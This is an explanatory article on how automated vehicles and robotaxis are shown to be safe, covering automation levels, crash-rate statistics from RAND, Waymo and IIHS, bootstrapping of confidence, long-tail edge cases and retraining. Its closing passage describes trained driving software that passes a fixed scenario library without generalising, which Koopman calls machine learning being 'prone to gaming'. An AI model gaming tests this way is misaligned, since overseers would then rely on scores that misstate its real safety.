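# Safety engineering for automated vehicles and the problem of testing judgment

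## What must be shown before a car drives without a person

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for some or all of a trip. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, while engaged, perform the whole driving task with no person supervising the road. Vehicles with an ADS already carry paying passengers, mostly as robotaxis, which people hail through an app and which arrive with nobody in the driver's seat. Before a vehicle drives this way, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. That decision draws on safety engineering, the practice of finding how a system could cause harm, designing against that harm, and showing with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

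Robotaxi fleets are still small but growing fast. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Chinese operator Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September, according to its stock exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026), and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. Its competitor Apollo Go has reached 30 cities and driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously, according to its owner Baidu (2026), which did not give a fleet size with those figures.

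World totals are less certain. The Korea Herald reported that the International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in the United States and China in 2025, while *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (Malinga, 2026) cites a count of 6,500 for the whole world at the end of that year. The counts presumably use different definitions of a robotaxi. Both are out of date, since Waymo and Pony.ai together now have more than 7,200. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

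### Automation levels and the missing supervisor

The industry uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering body, that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a vehicle that can drive wherever a person could). At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human intervention within defined areas and conditions. Commercial robotaxis operate at Level 4, while about half of the world's new cars in 2025 had Level 2 systems, according to Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. The levels describe which parts of the driving the machine does, but not how well it does them.

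Going from Level 2 to Level 4 removes the driver who catches the software's mistakes. If the software fails to brake for one stopped vehicle in 10,000, and a supervising driver misses one in 100 of those failures, the car will hit one stopped vehicle in a million. Without the driver, the same software would hit one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. So a good record under supervision reflects the software and driver together, and is weak evidence of how safe the software is alone.

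Even that calculation overstates how well a supervisor performs, because people who watch a machine that rarely errs tend to stop paying attention. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a driver-assistance system involved in at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, which left 15 people injured and one dead. They attribute the eventual recall partly to the system's weak enforcement of driver attention. Their paper is about how much of the industry's idea of safety assumes a human driver. For example, engineers who follow ISO 26262, the main international standard on dangerous malfunctions in road vehicles, rate a hazard partly by its controllability, meaning how easily the driver could prevent the harm. It is hard to know how to rate controllability when the car has no driver.

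A human driver also decides whether to set out. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. In older safety-critical systems, a person enforces such limits, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that an ADS has to enforce its own limits, and that it also needs an acceptably safe response when conditions change without warning and push it outside the ODD mid-trip.

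Companies revise these limits as they learn. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its software might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a proper remedy, according to a recall letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). These changes made the cars less likely to encounter floods but did not improve how they handled them.

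### How an automated driving system works

Most systems run through the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings. Localisation software works out where the vehicle is, usually by comparing sensor data with a detailed map. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction software estimates where each object will go next, and planning software picks a path and a speed. Control software turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Some developers combine several of these steps in one neural network, but the system still does much the same work.

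A woman walks towards the road from behind a parked van. The Scientific American essay *Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test* breaks this encounter into a chain of probabilities: that the shape is a person, that she is walking towards the road, that she will step into it, and that the car can stop before it reaches her. An early error carries through to the later steps, so if the perception software has merged her outline with the van, the planner has no pedestrian to brake for. Koopman and Widen describe a real failure of this sort. A robotaxi was following a long articulated bus, and its sensors detected both halves, but the tracking software discarded the rear half in favour of the front, and the car ran into the back of the bus.

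Developers use machine learning at nearly every step, because nobody can write down by hand what all pedestrians look like. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the main methods. Perception relies heavily on supervised learning, in which developers show a network many labeled examples, such as an image labeled "pedestrian", and adjust the network until its outputs match the labels. A network can also learn to predict one part of a recorded trajectory from the rest, which suits forecasting other people's movements. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Pony.ai combines methods. It pre-trains its driving software in basic skills, then uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train it in varied and complicated traffic, aiming to overcome the limits of human driving data.

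Training produces a very large set of numbers. A reviewer can read a hand-written rule that makes a car stop at red lights and check it for mistakes, but there is no such line of code for recognizing a woman behind a van.

### Training, testing and safety engineering

The woman behind the van also helps to separate three activities that people outside the field often run together.

Training fits the software's behaviour to data. Developers gather recordings of people who step out near parked vehicles, label them, and adjust the networks until the software detects such people and brakes. If the recordings include few people in wheelchairs or few scenes at dusk, the software may handle those cases poorly, and training will not necessarily reveal the problem.

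Testing samples a car's behaviour. For example, engineers might put a dummy behind a van on a closed track and send the car past it 200 times, at different speeds and in different light. They learn how often the car stopped in those runs. How far that result applies to the street depends on how closely the runs resemble street driving and on how rare failures must be. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study, as saying that machine learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas a safety-critical system should err about once in a billion. His colleague Thomas Dietterich says that machine learning has mostly pursued good average accuracy, while safety depends on the worst case.

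Safety engineering starts with a harm, such as a car hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, and works back to its possible causes. The car's neural network might misclassify her, or the brakes might fail. The car might also hit her even though everything worked as designed, because the van blocked its sensors' view of her.

A car can detect a person immediately and still be too close to stop. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. At 50 km/h it would pass every track test in which the dummy appears 25 metres ahead, but it would hit a real person who appears 12 metres ahead. Requiring the car to slow down beside parked vans helps with this, while more training on pictures of pedestrians does not. The engineers would then need evidence that the car obeys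 the requirement, that a second sensor or a separate braking function covers for a missed detection, and that the remaining risk is tolerable. Tests will provide some of this evidence, but they cannot replace the rest of safety engineering.

### Skill, crash rates and acceptable safety

"The car is safe" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is often offered in support of another.

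The most modest claim is that the vehicle has driving skills, such as keeping its lane, obeying signals, giving way and stopping for people. Tests and demonstrations can provide direct evidence of these skills. Judgment is a separate ability. It means noticing when something is wrong or unfamiliar, foreseeing danger, and choosing a sensible action when no rule or practised skill determines what to do.

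In May 2026, a Waymo car came to a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the automated driving system correctly recognised the signal to stop, and the car halted at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the way ahead was clear, the car moved off, although the officer had not waved it on, and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain an officer's command while the officer was hidden from view.

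A person at that line would have known, without an update, that an officer who drops out of view for a moment is still in charge of the junction, and that traffic blocking the view is a reason to wait. One could call this a missing skill, since Waymo has already issued an update for it. But society presumes this judgment of any adult with a driving licence, and nobody has yet shown that a test can establish it for a computer driver.

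A stronger claim is that the vehicle crashes less than people do. This is a statistical claim about totals, so a vehicle could satisfy it despite odd gaps in its skills if it made up for them elsewhere, for example by avoiding the crashes people cause when they drink or text. The corresponding criterion is positive risk balance, which requires that automated vehicles cause less total harm than the human driving they replace.

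The decision to release the vehicle depends on showing that it is acceptably safe. Carmakers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. No instrument can measure whether a risk is unreasonable in this sense, and the National Academies committee thought that engineers, companies, regulators and the public need to settle the tolerable level through dialogue.

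A vehicle can meet one criterion and fail the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers seriously injure 100 people over a certain distance and an ADS would injure 60. The ADS has a positive risk balance. But if 15 of those 60 were children it hit while passing stopped school buses, and human drivers would have hit only two, few parents would accept the lower total as an answer. NHTSA would not have to accept it either, since it can treat a behaviour linked to a pattern of harm as a defect, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically weighed a vehicle's net risk against that of human drivers. A similar conflict exists now, though without the injuries in this example. Waymo maintains that its cars outperform comparable human benchmarks and sharply reduce crashes that cause injury. In the same month as the recalls, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo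 cars for passing stopped school buses, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Crash totals leave out some harm. San Francisco's fire department logged 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, often by standing still. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of them were around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district, which raises the question of who bears the remaining risk.

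A vehicle can also pass the test for every single hazard and still cause more harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, carmakers tend to assess hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. If engineers accept 300 hazards that each cause half an injury over the same hypothetical distance, the total is 150 injuries, 50% more than human drivers cause. That total could be judged unreasonable too, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, does direct attention to the overall risk. The comparison also depends on what the vehicle replaces. A robotaxi as safe as an ordinary car adds to the total harm if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, because buses are much safer than cars.

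### Who decides

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards, through investigations and recalls, if a vehicle breaks a standard or has a defect. Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, which requires an authority to approve a model before anyone may sell it. Parties to a 1958 UN agreement accept one another's approvals, and new UN rules will extend this arrangement to vehicles with an ADS. The United States and China are not parties to the agreement.

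Self-certification shows less about the safety of an ADS than about that of an airbag, because the federal standards consist of specific tests for specific features, mostly of conventional cars. Koopman and Widen call compliance necessary but not sufficient. The states issue licences and have traditionally judged drivers, and an ADS is both car and driver. States can act on their own, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. Still, the company that built the system is usually the first to decide that it is ready. According to Koopman and Widen, Waymo and its former rival Cruise have relied mainly on positive risk balance when making that case to the public, so the record of miles and crashes is the natural place to start.

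## What crash-free miles can show

If a robotaxi fleet drives ten million miles without a death, that is encouraging. But Americans drive about 92 million miles per traffic death, so ten million miles of ordinary human driving would also be free of deaths about nine times in ten. A record without deaths is strong evidence of safety only if a dangerous fleet would probably have had a fatal crash over the same distance.

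### The zero-event bound

Let *p* be the probability of a death in any one mile. If *p* is the same for every mile, and one mile has no effect on the next, a fleet has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of driving *n* miles without a death. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is tiny, *n* is about 3/*p*. So to show that an event happens no more than once in a given distance, a fleet must drive three times that distance without one. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a fleet matches that rate takes about 275 million miles without a death. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020),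 Simon Burton of Bosch applies the same rule to German collisions, which happen about once in 3.85 million km, so a fleet would need to drive 11.6 million km without one.

If a death occurs during the test, the vehicles must drive farther to show the same thing. If *m* is the number of deaths expected over the whole distance at the human rate, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*). This falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74, which corresponds to about 435 million miles. With two deaths, the required distance is about 578 million miles.

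The "95% confidence" in such claims means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a record this good. It does not mean that the fleet is 95% likely to be safer than people, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death.

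The formula also assumes that the risk per mile stays constant, that the software doesn't change, and that future roads, weather and traffic resemble past ones. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) think it is tolerable to treat trips as independent when mishaps are rare. They are less willing to assume that conditions stay the same. Summer driving, for instance, is not a fair sample of winter driving.

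### The RAND study

In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how long a company would have to drive its cars to prove them safe. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, then had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock imagined a larger fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, which would cover about 22 million miles a year. They calculated how long this fleet would have to drive to answer three questions, each at 95% confidence.

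| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures at all, is the rate at most the human one? | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Is the rate lower than the human one, if it is in fact 20% lower? | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

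Estimating a fleet's death rate takes so long because the precision depends on how many deaths there are to count. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 deaths. For showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, some accounts give 5 billion miles and others 11 billion, and both figures are in the report. A fleet that really was 20% safer would have a 50% chance of demonstrating it after 5 billion miles and an 80% chance after 11 billion.

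Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their vehicles were safe before release just by test driving them. In a mailing-list exchange that Chambers (2025) reproduces in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones called the estimate of 400 years for a 100-car fleet silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini replied that the RAND report was about how to justify mass operation in the first place, and a company cannot use a mass fleet to provide that justification.

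Whether miles driven can show that a fleet is safer than human drivers depends a great deal on how much safer it is. By March 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, about ten times as much as RAND's hypothetical fleet. At that rate, 275 million miles takes 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years. The 11 billion figure assumes an improvement of only 20% over human drivers. If a fleet caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would have about an 87% chance of being shown to be safer within 578 million miles.

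### Waymo's record

The most public evidence comes from Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that American operators must file with NHTSA. It compares them with a human baseline drawn from police crash records and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo weights the baseline toward the districts where its cars drive most.

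| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. Waymo shows its intervals as error bars, while the table's intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human baseline as exact. They account for chance but not for a badly chosen baseline.

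The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at human rates. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

An independent study reached a similar overall result with less data. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, examined incident reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed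 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower.

No other operator's record allows this comparison in the United States. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators without needing mileage, but that method cannot show how often anyone crashes. Baidu's 390 million autonomous kilometres yield no crash rate without a matching count of crashes.

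### Which human drivers?

The measured reduction in crashes depends on the human baseline. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where its cars drive, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Its San Francisco cars show a 90% reduction against the local baseline, but would show 66% against the Phoenix one. Because rates vary this much between places, Waymo uses local baselines, and a comparison with the whole country would mean little.

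Crash rates can also mislead when one counts crashes and the other counts the vehicles involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that crashed as often as everyone else would therefore have 3.3 crashes per million miles of its own driving, and would look over 70% worse than average if that were compared with the national 1.9. Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes for both its own fleet and the human drivers it is compared with.

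NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its baseline for injury crashes to account for them. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

Critics' main objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman considers it unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety equipment, driving slowly on good roads, with a population that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in 20-year-old cars. Waymo answers that the average is the right baseline for measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It adds that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate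 their crash rate.

A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, partly addresses whether vehicle age explains Waymo's advantage. It compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, only slightly smaller than its advantage over drivers in general.

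One can at least test how much it matters whether the human baseline includes drivers who aren't sober. Suppose sober, attentive drivers would have had half as many crashes as the baseline predicts. Waymo's 3 serious crashes would then compare with 29 instead of 58, a 90% reduction, and its injury crashes would still be 64% lower. Only a very unusual group of human drivers would crash rarely enough to eliminate differences this large.

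Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Since airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, this counts against another objection, that injury crashes fell because robotaxis often travel empty and so have fewer people in them to hurt.

Differences in roads and driving conditions are harder to correct for. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get little or no snow. It also cannot adjust for time of day, because its traffic data are annual averages, even though crash rates are higher late at night. City results also depend on which crashes one counts. For San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes, while Waymo found a 90% reduction in injury crashes over a longer period. In Austin, where IIHS had little data, it found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

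### The case for expanding now

Robotaxi companies can use these figures to argue that delaying robotaxis also harms people, since crashes killed more than 39,000 people in the United States in one year. If Waymo's estimates are right, human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over the same miles that its cars drove. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares the evidence for robotaxis to the results of a medical trial. Doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. The neurosurgeon thinks robotaxis have reached that point.

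Waiting for a much better vehicle could also lead to more deaths. Strigini (2021) cites a 2017 RAND estimate that introducing automated vehicles soon, when they prevent 10% of deaths, would save more lives over 30 years than waiting until they prevent 90%. He adds that the public may dislike this transfer of risk, since automated vehicles may kill different people than human drivers would have.

Schneier also quotes an author who uses the medical comparison the opposite way, finding it odd that road trials continue after deaths that would have halted a drug trial. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because people die during drug trials too, and what matters is whether more of them die with the drug than without it. The neurosurgeon's version has a different weakness, since a robotaxi's software, unlike a pill, changes after the trial.

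### Software that keeps changing

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. Chambers, a systems engineer, holds that changing a single line of code, or one parameter in a neural network, invalidates any safety claim based on past operation. Burton likewise writes that testers would need to start again after every change to the system or its surroundings. They are right on a strict reading of the zero-event bound, because any such change may alter *p*.

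If miles driven by an old version stopped counting after every change, a fleet's history would become worthless every few weeks, which is hard to believe. Bishop and colleagues suggest that if engineers can show convincingly that a change did not make the vehicle less safe, they can count the old miles as if the new version had driven them, and any error will be on the cautious side. The hard part is showing that the change did no harm. With machine learning, they warn, repairs may push the failure rate up and down without a clear downward trend.

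The stability of Waymo's results is some evidence that its changes have not done much harm overall. Waymo reported a reduction in serious-injury crashes of 92% after 170 million miles and 94% after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The reduction reached 95% at 271 million. But these figures are cumulative, so a bad recent version would barely change them.

A bad update also takes a long time to show up in crash counts. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one per 90 million. If an update tripled that rate, the fleet would still average 30 million miles between serious crashes. At 4 million miles a week, that is more than seven weeks, with every car running the faulty version. A good record therefore supports confidence in the process that produced past releases more than in the next release. Waymo says it also judges each new version by a separate set of safety criteria before release.

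### Too few deaths to count

The data now support many firm conclusions about injury and airbag crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. The serious-injury result is also statistically solid, although it depends on only three crashes. But Waymo says it has not driven enough to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and Koopman says no company has.

At least one person has died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled, according to the Arizona news report *Data*. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault must include this one, which raises the relevant distance from 275 million miles to at least 435 million. Even if this was the only death in 271 million miles, the true death rate could be as high as 1.75 per 100 million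 miles, about 60% above the 2013 national average.

Serious injuries are a reasonable but imperfect guide to deaths. A vehicle could avoid nearly all common crashes and still mishandle a rare situation and kill people. Waymo offers other evidence, including simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover the ways people cause fatal crashes, but an ADS may cause them in other ways.

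Because deaths are too scarce to settle the comparison quickly, *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argues for showing that a vehicle is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, rather than proving it is better. This requires considerably fewer miles. A fleet with one death can rule out twice the 2013 death rate after about 218 million miles, and Waymo has driven more than that. But society then has to accept the vehicle without knowing whether it is as safe as human drivers or nearly twice as deadly. It already accepts a similar uncertainty about new teenage drivers. The number of teenagers is limited, however, and they get better with age, whereas a company can put the same software in every car it owns.

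### Bootstrapping

A company that needs crash-free miles to justify a large fleet, and a large fleet to gather those miles, can try to build up both in stages. It runs a few cars, uses their crash-free record to justify running more, and repeats the process. This is called bootstrapping, and most robotaxi companies expand in roughly this way.

Bishop and colleagues worked out how much confidence each stage can support. They estimate how likely the fleet is to get through the next stage without a mishap, rather than trying to prove that the death rate is tiny. The estimate takes into account a clean record so far and some confidence from before launch, and assumes the worst about everything else.

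Suppose engineers are 90% confident before launch that a vehicle has no fault that could ever cause a crash. It then drives a million miles without one, and they want to run five million more. The worst fault would be rare enough to have caused no crash so far but common enough to cause one soon. A fault with a 70% chance of causing no crash in a million miles is close to the worst. With such a fault possible, the clean record raises their confidence that there is no fault only from 90% to about 93%. They can be 94% confident of five million more crash-free miles, which includes the small chance that a fault exists but causes no crash over that distance.

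The engineers had most of that 94% confidence before the car had driven at all. To be 95% confident that another stage will be crash-free, they need 82% confidence before launch if the stage is as long as the whole record so far. If it is 100 times as long, they need 95% before launch, so the crash-free record adds almost nothing to their confidence.

A growing fleet also uses up the allowance faster. After one year, a fleet of constant size would take five more years to drive five times its past mileage. If the company has been adding cars at a steady rate and continues to do so, the fleet would take less than 18 months.

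The method assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, and a single mishap destroys the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues think it is suitable throughout the working lives of machines that do simple tasks in protected places, such as heavy trucks in a mine. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the early period. A complicated car will have faults, so engineers would have to start out confident that its failure rate is very low and gather more evidence as the fleet grows.

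Koopman rejects the version that relies on miles alone. His talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) contends that both this version and arguments that rest on a vehicle being "probably perfect" expose other road users to undue risk. By the zero-event bound, a million miles without a death rules out only death rates above about three per million miles, which is 275 times the human rate. That record is compatible with 30 deaths over the company's next ten million miles. Nobody expects that many, but the reasons for expecting fewer come from something other than the miles already driven.

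Koopman sees the same flaw in releasing software updates to a few cars first. If 100 cars each drive 1,000 miles in a week without an injury crash, that rules out only rates above 30 such crashes per million miles, eight times the human rate in Waymo's cities. A trial week can catch a disastrous update but could easily miss one that is merely dangerous. He proposes bootstrapping instead on the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A company would then expand because it had better grounds for believing the argument, not just because nothing had gone wrong yet.

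This criticism seems right about miles alone, and Bishop and colleagues would largely agree, since their own figures depend on confidence in the vehicle's safety before launch. They disagree with it more about whether a crash-free record can add anything useful. It can if each stage of deployment is not much longer than the record before it and the company had good evidence of safety before launch.

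### The risk of gathering miles

Other people have to share the road with a fleet while it builds its record. Over the 275 million miles that the zero-event bound requires, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would kill three people on average. A fleet ten times as dangerous would kill 30 if nobody stopped it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The pedestrian bore the risk of a programme that was still gathering evidence about whether its cars were safe. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on designing vehicles so that engineers can verify their safety, lists the death among the reasons the public doubts the technology. It also reports that Waymo had driven 20 million miles, a distance over which average American drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths. So even three years after the Tempe death, a leading company had driven far too few miles to establish a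 death rate.

Developers usually limit this risk by putting a trained person behind the wheel, but better software does not always make such testing safer. Suppose an early version makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and an alert supervisor misses one in 10,000 of them. That leaves one uncorrected mistake per million miles. A later version makes one only every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor has grown bored and misses one in 20. That leaves one uncorrected mistake every 200,000 miles, five times as many, even though the software errs 100 times less often. The most dangerous period may come when the car is good enough that its supervisor stops paying close attention but not good enough to drive without one. A company should therefore tighten supervision then, and it needs other evidence of safety before removing the supervisor.

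## What training and scenario tests leave uncovered

When a car makes a mistake, developers can retrain its software on similar situations. They can also use test tracks and simulators to stage emergencies that a car might meet only once in years of driving. These methods find faults much faster than ordinary driving does, but it is hard to estimate how many remain.

### The training loop

The basic routine starts with a failure, such as a car that brakes late for a child in a yellow raincoat. Engineers replay the recording to find which part of the software went wrong. They search the fleet's logs for similar scenes, label them, add them to the training data and retrain the network. Then they check that the new version brakes in time, rerun their older tests and send the update to the fleet.

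The raincoat example resembles a real case that Koopman recalls in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. An early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, however common it is in real life.

An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign may be about to cross, and the car can go once the person has crossed. A construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole is ordering traffic to stop, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the car also has to learn what each arrangement of them means.

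In conventional engineering, testers check a product against written requirements. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) points out that in machine learning the training data take the place of the requirements, and nobody knows how to tell whether the data are complete. The paper adds that a network may respond differently to two scenes that look almost the same to a person. Engineers who have corrected a network's failure to recognize people in yellow raincoats therefore still need to check whether it recognizes people in orange ponchos.

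Sometimes the retraining doesn't work. Koopman cites Waymo's trouble teaching its cars to stop for school buses, even with a school district's help. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one network handles most of the driving task, makes unwanted behavior harder to remove, but says the cause is still unclear.

### The arithmetic of the long tail

The loop works well if a limited number of situations cause most of the trouble. Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles. These situations could come from 100 types that each occur once per million miles, or from 100,000 types that each occur once per billion miles. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so the company cannot use it to tell which case it faces.

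If a type occurs on average *r* times per mile, the chance that it has not appeared after *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). After 10 million miles, that chance is about 1 in 22,000 for each type on the short list and 99% for each type on the long list.

| After 10 million miles | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises so far | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types never met | almost certainly none | about 99,000 of 100,000 |
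| Miles between surprises, once engineers fix every type met | practically unlimited | about 10,100 |

With the long list, engineers could fix nearly a thousand separate problems and improve the car by 1%. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives the same example with events 100 times rarer, where a billion miles of testing and fixing increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

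A bigger fleet helps, but slowly. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's driverless total, a fleet would encounter about 24% of the long list. It would need about 690 million miles to encounter half.

A company can get some idea of which list it has by counting repeats. With the short list, almost every surprise after 10 million miles is of a type the engineers have seen before, whereas with the long list, about 990 of the first 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their type so far. The Good–Turing estimate uses that share, 99%, as the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type. The result depends on how engineers define a type, since filing every wet road under "water" would make the list look shorter.

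The example also assumes that each repair fixes only one type. Networks generalise, so training on one odd vehicle may help with others. But even if every repair also fixed nine other types on the long list, 90% of the list would remain.

Nobody has established whether the surprises on real roads are closer to a short list or a long one, technically called a heavy tail distribution. Koopman put a question mark after that term in his 2018 slides. He now thinks it will easily take another decade to catch enough edge cases that we can live with the rest, if it can be done at all. Waymo's low injury rate suggests that most surprises on the streets it now drives end harmlessly, but new cities and weather will bring different ones.

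### When a fix breaks something else

Retraining a network to fix one fault changes the same numbers that produce its good behaviour elsewhere. A network trained on many more examples of people in yellow raincoats might start mistaking yellow signs for people and braking for them. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly. Outsiders have little evidence of how often this happens in robotaxis, because they rarely see what a company's tests caught before release.

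Engineers usually check new software by replaying old recordings through it, so that they don't need new road tests after every change. This is less useful if the company has also replaced or moved a sensor, because the old recordings no longer match what the car would detect. Recorded traffic also can't react to what the new software does. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the car behind will still follow its recorded path and pass through it in the replay.

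Replaying old failures can also miss new ones. Suppose an update fixes a mistake that occurred once in 10 million miles but introduces another that occurs once in a million. The car is now worse, yet it may pass every test in the library, including the one that prompted the update.

A fixed library of test scenarios becomes less informative the more developers use it. Suppose a car fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios, and engineers add those 50 to the training data. The next version may pass all 1,000 without being much better at scenarios it has never seen. Training rewards whatever raises the score, and Koopman describes machine learning as "prone to gaming" for this sort of reason.

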